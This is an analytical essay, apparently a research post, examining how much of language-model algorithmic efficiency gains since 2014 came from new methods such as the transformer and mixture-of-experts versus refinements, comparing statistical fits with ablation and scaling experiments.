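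Company spending gives some idea of how much work goes unpublished. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Press reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, but the research cost had been spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give about $400 million.

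A later comparison, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), puts final runs at 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The latter two are much smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of FLOPs is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

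The other 90% at OpenAI includes learning-rate sweeps and data generation as well as tests of new architectures, so it isn't the share of new methods. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown. Anthropic has begun to publish more, but with different categories. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%. Neither figure separates new methods from refinements.

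Better records might not solve the problem, because one experiment can both help develop a new method and make a known one more efficient. A fair test of a new architecture requires tuning its learning rate at several model sizes. That tuning is efficiency work, but it is also needed to find out whether the new method works. Runs that establish a scaling law are just as hard to assign to one category, since developers use the results to plan models of every kind.

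Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, had a similar difficulty defining which uses of compute improve AI capabilities. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification and chose to count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because that is the safer mistake for a policy meant to slow AI down. A similar rule wouldn't help divide past research between new methods and refinements, because misclassifying work in one direction is no safer than in the other.

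## What share do statistical fits to past models give to the transformer?

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the 22,000x total came from the transformer, by adding one term to the equation behind that total. On a logarithmic scale, they put its share at about 20% in the first version of the study and 23% in the final one. Both figures are very uncertain, and they cover only the transformer, not new methods as a whole.

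### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. They needed each model's publication date, its number of parameters, the size of its training text and its score on one of three standard test collections, two of which consist of Wikipedia articles. About 231 models had all four. Since papers often report several variants of the same model, the main analysis used at most three per paper.

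Their starting point was the scaling law from the Chinchilla study, which separates the effect of model size from the effect of data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor that no model can get below. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having too little text. (These exponents apply to parameters and text separately, not to compute.)

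To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(gt) and D_eff = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are rates of progress. If h is 0.7, a model published a year later gets as much from a text as an earlier model would from one twice as long. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at rate g + h. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

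In the first version of the study, the best fit had g at about 0.06 and h at about 0.90, which gives a halving time of just under nine months. Refitting the equation to resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months. The evidence is too weak to conclude from the best-fit values that nearly all the progress came from getting more out of data, because in the resampled fits a higher g went with a lower h, and only their sum was reasonably stable.

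Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation and tested each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The variant they preferred sets E to zero, because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably, and gives each test collection its own A and B. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses.

The 22,000x figure is an extrapolation. The final version's median halving time across variants is 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings in nine years, or a gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data.

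The nine years run from 2014, the year of the earliest model with known training compute, to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, apply the figure to 2012–2023 instead, which is why their unexplained factor is only 6.5. If efficiency improved at the nine-year rate for all eleven years, the total gain would be about 200,000x, and the unexplained factor would be about 60.

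### The transformer's term

The dataset included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a factor s between 0 and 1:

L = s × (A/N_effᵅ + B/D_effᵝ) for transformers, and the same without s for all other models

In the first version, s was about 0.954, so a transformer's loss was typically 4.6% lower than that of a non-transformer with the same number of parameters, amount of training text and publication date.

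The next step was to convert the transformer's 4.6% advantage in loss into compute, by estimating how much more compute the other model would need to catch up. In this fit, loss falls very slowly as parameters and training text increase, with exponents of about 0.079 for parameters and 0.029 for text. If a developer spends 7.2 times as much compute and splits the increase equally, parameters and text both grow by a factor of 2.7. The parameter term then falls by about 7.5% and the text term by about 2.8%, so the whole loss falls by a percentage between the two, which is roughly the transformer's advantage. The median estimate of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 7.2x.

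The transformer's share is log(7) ÷ log(20,000), or about 20%. At the study's average pace, the transformer was worth nearly two years of progress.

Loss responds so weakly to compute that a small error in the estimated reduction in loss becomes a large error in the compute-equivalent gain. The 95% interval was 3% to 7% for the reduction in loss, but 3.3x to 45.7x for the compute-equivalent gain. Even with the total gain fixed at 20,000x, the transformer's share could range from 12% to 39%.

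### Two versions and a stray 60x

Before presenting the study at the NeurIPS conference in late 2024, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors. They also changed how they combined the variants of the equation, so that the combined result better reflected how much the variants' results differed.

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred variant | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3–11.3) |
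| Halving time, variants combined | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (90% interval 1.7–22.5) |
| Transformer's reduction in loss | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Transformer's gain | 7.2x (95% interval 3.3x–45.7x) | 9.6x (90% interval 4.3x–34.5x) |
| Transformer's log share | about 20% | about 23% |
| Chinchilla's gain at the size of PaLM | 4x | 1.6x |

The transformer's share changed little relative to its original uncertainty, but Chinchilla's gain changed much more. Ho and colleagues had calculated Chinchilla's gain separately, by comparing the older scaling law with the newer one. At 1.6x, it accounts for only about 5% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Some of the old numbers remain in the final version, where the conclusion still gives the transformer's gain as between 3x and 46x.

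Gundlach and colleagues write that the 2024 study attributes a 60x gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers, which would be 41% of 22,000x on a logarithmic scale. Both versions of that study estimate a much smaller gain. They also mention a 61x gain, but that figure comes from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent system at translating English into French.

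This is probably where the 60x came from, although Gundlach and colleagues don't explain their figure. A translation result is a poor substitute for the fitted estimate, partly because the two systems were three years apart, so the 61x includes whatever else researchers had improved in the meantime. Ho and colleagues didn't find a share of 40%, but it may still be right, since it is only just above the top of their fitted range.

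### Why this is not the share of new methods

Even if the transformer's share were 23%, the other 77% would still be in g and h, which combine the effects of new optimisers, better-tuned learning rates, the Chinchilla correction, cleaner data and everything else that improved between 2014 and 2023. The share of new methods could therefore be anything from 23% to 100%. Ho and colleagues say their approach can't reliably measure specific innovations or distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

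Fitting the trend to non-transformers alone might have shown how fast the field was progressing without the new architecture, but it left only about half the data. In the final version, the 90% interval for the doubling time of efficiency ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, and a negative doubling time means that algorithms were getting worse.

The factor s may not isolate the effect of the architecture either. Around the time of the first GPT models, developers also switched from whole words to pieces of words as tokens. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which this change alone cut an LSTM's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 30%. For a model with a perplexity of 30, that lowers the loss by roughly 10%, about twice the advantage that the fit gives transformers. Allowing for vocabulary size hardly changed the overall halving time, which supports the estimate of the trend but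 not of s. However, s could also understate the transformer's advantage, because transformers make better use of long texts and the researchers did not control for the length of text a model could see.

Another problem is that the 23% divides a gain from the fit that includes s by a total from fits that omit it. In the final version's fit with s, the central parameter values imply that everything apart from the transformer improved by about 12x a year, but in the preferred fit without s, all progress, including the transformer, comes to only about 4x a year. Using the 12x rate for the non-transformer part of the total would cut the transformer's share to about 9%. The parameters are too noisy to put much trust in either percentage.

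### Some labs have better algorithms than others

The equation implies that everyone who publishes in the same year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe and can bias the result in either direction.

If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some of the reduction in loss that came from better algorithms. It therefore overstates the value of data and understates the rate of progress. If labs with excellent algorithms instead use less data, because a modest dataset is enough to beat their competitors, the fit understates the value of data and overstates progress. Whitfill proves this for a simplified equation that includes only data, and says it is hard to know which case is closer to the truth.

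He also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates but with invented differences in skill. In these simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when skill and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how widely skill varies between labs, which he had to assume.

The most worrying figure in the note is a ninefold difference in estimates of β, the exponent for text. Ho and colleagues got about 0.04, but experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The fit divides the yearly decline in loss by β to get the rate of progress, so using 0.37 would make the estimated progress about nine times slower.

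That factor applies to the growth rate, and growth compounds. If the rate was nine times slower, the total over nine years would be only about 3x, rather than the 2,200x (a tenfold reduction) that Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the criticism might suggest.

A total of 3x is very hard to accept, since it is below the low end of the interval for the transformer alone. The comparison of exponents is also less reliable than it looks, because the 0.37 describes how fast loss falls towards a floor, while the preferred fit has no floor. Leaving out the floor makes β too small, but it shrinks the yearly decline in roughly the same proportion, so their ratio could still be about right. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents from a variant with a floor, but that floor came out close to zero, so the variant barely tested the effect of a realistic one.

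Whitfill calls his calculation a "first-pass argument", and the factor of nine deserves little weight. His general objection is much stronger, and it also applies to s. If the labs that adopted transformers early were also better at everything else, part of the architecture's apparent advantage is due to those other strengths. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, has since written for Epoch AI that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

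Even without this bias, the total is very uncertain. Ho still gives 3x a year as the study's central estimate, but his recomputed interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. He labels it a 95% interval, though it matches the 90% interval in the published abstract, which gives halving times of 2 to 22 months. If the transformer's gain was 9.6x, its share would be two-thirds at a 22-month halving time and 6% at a 2-month one.

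### One multiplier for every scale

Because s is a single number, the transformer's gain in the fit hardly depends on the size of the training run. In the final version, the gain is 8.4x at 10²² FLOPs and 9.6x at 10²⁵. From scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much larger gain, about 77x at the compute levels of 2017 and much higher for later models.

Because architectures might scale differently, Ho and colleagues tested three variants of their statistical model that allowed for other kinds of scaling exponent, including exponents that change over time. These predicted the results almost as well as the preferred variant, so the dataset can't show whether the gain grows with compute. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOPs. That range is too narrow to distinguish even the exponents of the two best-known scaling laws.

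If the transformer's advantage does grow with compute, a constant s can't capture that growth. Developers trained larger models every year, so an advantage that increases with size also increases with time, and the fit would count much of it as general progress, in g and h. The 23% figure would then underestimate the transformer's share, perhaps by a lot. This may also be the main reason the experimental reconstruction, which lets the gain grow, gives a share about three times as high.

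Any fit of this type has to assume some form of scaling law, and the assumed law is unlikely to be exactly true. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that such fits are attractive because they average over different levels of performance, whereas a direct comparison at one chosen level can give halving times that differ by a factor of ten.

### Newer estimates of the total

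Several earlier estimates of the total rate seemed to agree, but later ones are mostly higher. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three of the earlier ones: the 8-month halving time, Amodei's guess of 4x a year, and an estimate of about 3x a year based on the falling prices of open models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a general capability score instead of loss. The score combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. The paper assumes that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is how much capability rises with each unit of log(compute) and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

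To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families. Models in one family share a training recipe, so differences in skill between labs can't distort the comparison. This answers part of Whitfill's objection. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding those trained to imitate larger ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The annual efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x.

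The result depends heavily on which model family supplies k. The first Llama models give 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Their full range is 1x to 50x. They also assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

Anson Ho's own best guess in 2026, again for Epoch AI, was about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Unlike the 2024 estimate, it includes post-training. He found the number suspicious because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two don't look that different as algorithms. He suspects that better data and improvements that grow with scale explain much of the gap.

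Neither of the newer estimates separates new methods from refinements. In the 2025 study, b goes up whether a lab invents an architecture, filters its data better or tunes its settings, and Ho's guess covers all software progress at once. Nor can we use them to update the transformer's share, because almost every model they cover is a transformer, which leaves little to compare it with.

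## What do experiments that remove or swap innovations find?

It is hard to isolate a single innovation with statistical fits because the models they cover differ in dozens of ways. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training two models on the same text, with the same tokenizer and equally careful tuning, and changing only the part being studied. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and extrapolated their results to the compute levels of 2023. In the latest version, from November 2026, new methods account for 72% or 88% of the progress they could explain, depending on how we classify the Chinchilla correction.

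### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters on web text, using 20 tokens per parameter. One run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs by the usual rule for estimating training compute, roughly a ten-billionth of what GPT-4 took. They then replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, tried several learning rates for each variant, and compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

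| Change from older to newer component | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Turns errors into changes to the parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the network where each token stands in the text | 1.44x |
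| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signals within a layer | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Normalises with a simpler calculation | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the step size during training | under 1.05x |

None of these changes reaches 2x, and the figures depend on the experimental setup. An earlier test of rotary encoding by other researchers gave only 1.1x to 1.3x. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to vary with text length, and their models processed only 128 tokens at a time.

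The researchers also built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting the normalisation, position encoding, SwiGLU and learning-rate schedule together. The gains measured separately for each change multiply to 3.55x, but the modern transformer was only 1.33x as efficient as the retro one. With the switch from LSTMs included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x. Both products are about 2.7 times the measured gain, so almost all of the overlap is among the later refinements.

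Removing one component from a modern transformer exaggerates how much that component added when developers first adopted it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it.

Because of this overlap, multiplying the results of separate ablations gives refinements too much credit. The product of 21.7x implies a gain of about 6.1x for the switch from an LSTM to the retro transformer. On a logarithmic scale, that is 59% of 21.7x, but 87% of the 7.9x that the researchers measured.

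Even at this one small scale, the 87% share depends on how the gains are measured. The 7.9x and 1.33x come from smooth curves fitted through many runs. Individual training runs put the modern transformer's advantage at 5.9x over the LSTM and 2.7x over the retro transformer. That leaves 2.2x for the change of architecture, or 44% of the total.

Small ablations also miss some benefits of the refinements. Several of the changes that saved little compute made training more stable, which matters a great deal when a run would otherwise fail after a month. The optimiser comparison used batches of 64 text samples, and plain gradient descent does fairly well at that size. With batches larger than 128, the researchers found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent. Large clusters need large batches to use their chips fully, so AdamW's gain may be larger in practice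 than 1.67x.

### Why a steeper curve makes a gain grow

The refinements and the transformer itself could also give bigger gains in larger models. Whether a gain grows with compute depends on the scaling exponents.

Suppose the old method's loss is A × C⁻ᵅ and the new method's is B × C⁻ᵝ, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. (These are exponents for compute, unlike the α and β in the Chinchilla formula.) A developer trains a model with the old method, using compute C. To match it, a second developer with the new method needs an amount C′ that satisfies

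B × C′⁻ᵝ = A × C⁻ᵅ

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (B/A)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C ÷ C′, which is

(A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The first factor is a constant, so the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). If α/β is 0.6, the exponent is 0.4, and multiplying compute by 100 multiplies the gain by 100^0.4, or about 6.3.

Here C is the old method's compute. If we use the new method's compute instead, the gain grows as that compute to the power β/α − 1, which is 0.67 in this example, so 100 times more compute makes the gain about 22 times larger. Both formulas describe the same pair of curves. When the old method's compute grows 100-fold, the new method needs only 16 times more to match it, so the same growth in the gain corresponds to a smaller increase in the new method's compute. A gain of "30x at 10¹⁸ FLOPs" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which model used the 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

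### Growing the LSTM and the transformer

To estimate the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million. They used 40 tokens per parameter so that every run reached the point where a larger model would have used the compute better. They tuned the learning rate at several sizes of each architecture and used the trend to set it for the other sizes. Then they subtracted an assumed minimum loss of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upwards.

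The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The retro and modern transformers had almost the same exponent, which suggests that the refinements separating them don't become much more valuable in larger models, though the researchers didn't scale up every refinement separately. The advantage of Adam (of which AdamW is a variant) over plain gradient descent also changed little with size.

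They analysed the Chinchilla correction without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla scaling law is right and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the Kaplan study's advice instead. The two recipes give the same model size at one level of compute, which Forethought puts at around 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the correction saves no compute there. The Kaplan recipe makes models too small below that level and too large above it, so the waste shrinks as compute approaches that level and grows beyond it. The waste stays below tenfold for most of the range between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOPs.

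### The reconstruction for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their estimate for a leading model in 2023. They based this estimate on a trend through many notable models, but GPT-4 used over a thousand times as much compute. The table breaks down both their total of 3,360x and the 22,000x they set out to explain.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Log share of 3,360x | Log share of 22,000x |
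|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352x | 72% | 59% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% | 13% |
| Other innovations | 2.6x | 12% | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5x | | 19% |

New methods account for 72% of the explained gain if the Chinchilla correction counts as retuning, and 88% if it counts as a new method. Refinements account for the rest. The 72% figure is better because the correction mainly fixed a bad setting.

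But the chain of comparisons uses LSTMs with the best balance of model size and training text that the researchers could find, while its first transformers have Kaplan's poor balance. The 352x is therefore the gain from switching to a poorly balanced transformer, and the 3.7x is the gain from then correcting the balance. If both architectures have a good balance, the switch alone is worth about 1,300x, or 88% of the total. The 72% is still defensible as a description of what happened, because developers did build unbalanced transformers, but they probably built unbalanced LSTMs too, and the reconstruction leaves those out.

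The last 12% includes mixture-of-experts as well as refinements. The 2.6x is roughly the 1.33x gain between the retro and modern transformers multiplied by 2x for mixture-of-experts, a figure taken from other studies. If mixture-of-experts also counts as a new method, the share from new methods rises to about 81% without Chinchilla and 97% with it. In the latter case, all measured refinements to the transformer since 2017 together contribute only about 3%.

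The 3,360x excludes gains from better data and tokenizers. In the earlier version, the researchers cited gains of about 3x from better datasets and 1.6x from better tokenizers, which together would account for most of the unexplained 6.5x. If so, little of the unexplained part could come from other new architectures, and the transformer's share of all progress is nearer 59% than 72%.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

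The largest transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the usual rule, and the reconstruction extends the curves to 65,000 times that amount. The fitted data span little more than a factor of ten, so small errors in the exponents could have very large effects.

As a rough check on this, the next table varies the LSTM's exponent while holding fixed the transformer's exponent, its advantage at the largest run, and the gains from everything else.

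| LSTM's scaling exponent | Transformer's gain at 2023 compute | Total gain | Transformer's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | about 720x | about 6,900x | 75% |
| 0.067 (as fitted) | 352x | 3,360x | 72% |
| 0.070 | about 180x | about 1,700x | 70% |
| 0.080 | about 29x | about 280x | 60% |
| 0.093 (same as the transformer's) | about 5x | about 46x | 41% |

Raising or lowering the exponent by 0.003 roughly doubles or halves the gain, but moves the share by only two or three percentage points. The share is more stable because it is calculated from logarithms, and because the transformer's gain also makes up most of the total it is divided by. The share falls below half only if the two architectures have nearly the same exponent, in which case the experiments would account for very little of the 22,000x.

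The same pattern appears across versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The first version, from November 2025, gave a total gain of 6,930x, with 725x from the transformer, and the 2026 conference abstract still gives that total. The latest version halves the transformer's gain, but the transformer's share of the total on a log scale fell only from 74% to 72%, and its combined share with Chinchilla only from 89% to 88%.

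Other errors could be larger than the table allows for. The fit assumes that both architectures have the same floor of 1.9 and that each follows a single power law over the whole range. If the LSTM's curve flattens early, no amount of compute would let it match a large transformer, and the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite. Nobody has tested this by training a 2017-style LSTM with 10²² FLOPs.

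### Did the LSTM get a fair trial?

A badly tuned LSTM would make the transformer look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues took most settings from a careful 2017 study of LSTMs with about 10 million parameters, and used one layer because that had worked best at this size. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. Memorisation was unlikely with so much text, and turning off dropout lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They tuned both architectures the same amount.

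Even with equal tuning, part of the measured gap may still come from the LSTMs' settings, because there has been hardly any research on how to scale LSTMs. Researchers spent years working this out for transformers, and it was still easy to get wrong, as the long use of the Kaplan recipe shows.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, an older recurrent network, and found that xLSTMs reached a lower training loss for the same compute. Their advantage was larger on long texts, because their compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length.

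This weakens the case for crediting the whole gain to attention, though it doesn't reduce what developers gained in 2017, when the xLSTM didn't exist. If nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might have found a better recurrent network well before 2024, and the loss to the field would have been much less than 352x. Christiano relied on this kind of counterfactual when he replied to the critic who said that LSTMs would have stopped language models from growing. The xLSTM makes his reply more plausible, but it came after seven years of research on transformers, and we can't tell how much it depended on that research.

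### Mixture-of-experts may also gain with scale

The reconstruction treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed 2x gain. Gundlach and colleagues chose that figure because several earlier comparisons had found gains of 2x or less, and the one that found larger gains hadn't matched the models' compute properly. Since then, researchers have found much larger gains, which increase with compute.

For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They varied the number and size of the experts and the fraction that each token uses. Smaller fractions always helped, down to the lowest they tried (0.8%), and the gain over an ordinary "dense" transformer grew with the training budget. Their formula predicts a gain of just over 7x at 10²² FLOPs for a model that uses about 3% of its experts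 on each token.

The researchers tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a dense transformer with 6.1 billion parameters. The other had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion of them for each token, and it matched the dense model's performance with less than a seventh of the compute.

The fitted coefficients imply that each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain from this design by about a quarter. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends much more on scale, more than doubling with each tenfold increase. The formula also puts the design's gain at between 4x and 5x at 10²⁰ FLOPs. According to Forethought, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates a 20x gain at that level. Both studies find that the gain grows with scale, but their estimates of its size differ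 by a factor of four or more.

The older estimates were low, perhaps partly because the best mixture-of-experts model uses less compute per token than the best dense model and is trained on more text. Training both with the dense model's recipe therefore puts the mixture-of-experts model at a disadvantage. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) confirms the shift towards more text but finds that it weakens as compute budgets grow. Going from one expert to 16 multiplied the best number of tokens per active parameter by about 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and by 3.0 at 10²¹. This is a reason for caution about extending the gains to the largest models, though a change in the best ratio of tokens to active parameters doesn't directly measure the gain.

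Replacing the 2x with 7x raises the total for 2023 to about 11,800x. The transformer's share falls to 63%, while mixture-of-experts has 21%, Chinchilla 14% and the other refinements 3%. With Chinchilla counted as retuning, new methods account for 83% if mixture-of-experts counts as new and 63% if it doesn't. These figures fit a history that runs to 2025 or later better than one that ends in 2023, because many of the better recipes for using experts came after 2023.

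### A second attempt to sort innovations by scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether limits on access to chips would stop algorithmic progress. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They classified seven innovations, mostly from published results, and tested five of them on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

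| Innovation | Class | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| The three above together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

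Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share their stored results, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse but recovered in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this recovery as support for the classification, but neither gain exceeds 1, so the experiment shows a penalty that fades at scale but no benefit.

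The reported losses are also inconsistent with those gains. In the larger model, both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 for sparse attention against 3.542). By the study's definition, a run that reaches the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, which would be better evidence for the classification than the published gains.

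The innovations classed as compute-independent also fit that label poorly. Their combined gain fell from 3.48x to 1.80x when the model roughly doubled in size, so their benefit seems to shrink with scale. The drop may partly reflect the training schedule, since every run stopped after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training. Two model sizes are too few to tell how much of the drop comes from scale.

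Unlike Gundlach's team, Sanderson and colleagues found little overlap between the gains. In the smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65x, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48x. Sanderson and colleagues added modern components to an older model, whereas Gundlach's team mostly removed them from a modern one. The Model T comparison suggests this difference could affect the results.

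For the largest innovations, the study relies on published results. It estimates a gain of 20x to 50x from the transformer, based on translation scores in the original 2017 paper, and 7x to 11x from mixture-of-experts. The 11x is the ratio of the chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which differ in much more than their use of experts. The estimate for sparse attention is 4.8x to 7x, but the 7x is a speed-up of the attention operation alone, so the saving over a whole training run would be smaller.

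*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an article about the study by a member of the team, puts the compute-dependent share of all past gains at "perhaps ~99%". Josephson doesn't show the calculation, but it appears to compare multipliers rather than logarithms. At the low end of each range, the compute-dependent gains multiply to 672x and the compute-independent ones to less than 3x, so 672 is over 99% of the sum. Measured in logarithms, the compute-dependent share is 86% at the low end and 89% at the high end.

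That is very close to Gundlach's 88% for innovations that depend on scale, but it isn't independent confirmation. The two studies agree mainly because both include the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues left out Chinchilla and instead counted sparse attention and mixture-of-experts, though Gundlach's team treats mixture-of-experts as scale-invariant. Neither figure measures the share of progress that came from new methods. The classification counts multi-query attention, a modest variation on a known mechanism, as scale-dependent like the transformer, but counts rotary encoding, arguably a more original idea, as scale-invariant.

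### Who earns the credit when compute grows?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM was about 77x at 2017 compute levels and had grown to 352x by 2023, even for developers who still used Kaplan's balance between model size and training data. This increase required only training larger transformers, without any new invention.

The growing advantage also explains why ever larger transformers show a 63% yearly improvement against LSTMs but not against dense transformers. Compute for leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage rises as compute to the power of about 0.34, the difference between the two scaling exponents. Growth in compute alone therefore multiplied the advantage by about 1.63 a year (4.2 to the power 0.34). Anson Ho, whose 2024 fit produced the 22,000x figure, now accepts in an Epoch AI article that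 much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a handful of such innovations.

One could credit the transformer's inventors with the whole 352x gain, because none of it would exist without the transformer. One could also credit them with only the 77x it was worth when it appeared, and credit the remaining factor of 4.6 to the companies that paid for larger training runs. Both are reasonable, since the extra gain needed both the invention and the money. The choice has little effect on the split between new methods and refinements. The transformer's log share is 86% using 352x and 82% using 77x, compared with the 2.6x from other innovations and leaving Chinchilla aside. The choice has a much larger effect on total algorithmic progress.

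In its notes, Forethought estimates that efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 given the actual growth in compute, a doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the estimated improvement would be only 155x, a doubling every 13 months.

The 21,400x figure comes from the first version of Gundlach's study. The later revision hardly changes the doubling time, because even halving the total would lengthen it by only half a month. The 155x figure is less certain because it doesn't appear in the text of either version, and the first version reports only about 20x progress over a decade at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which would mean a doubling time of more than two years.

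Part of the discrepancy may come from ambiguity about whether to hold the transformer's or the LSTM's compute fixed. If we extend the fitted curves from the 26x advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, an LSTM needs about 100x as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOPs. But an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOPs uses only about 28x as much compute as the transformer that matches it. A forecaster estimating how fast algorithms improve without more compute could use either number.

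Compute may also help researchers discover new methods. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs the transformer's advantage is under tenfold, and an idea with a smaller advantage at that scale might look useless in a small test but be excellent in a large one. Josephson concludes that access to large amounts of compute gives a developer a significant advantage in research. According to Josephson, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer organisations can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers can get.

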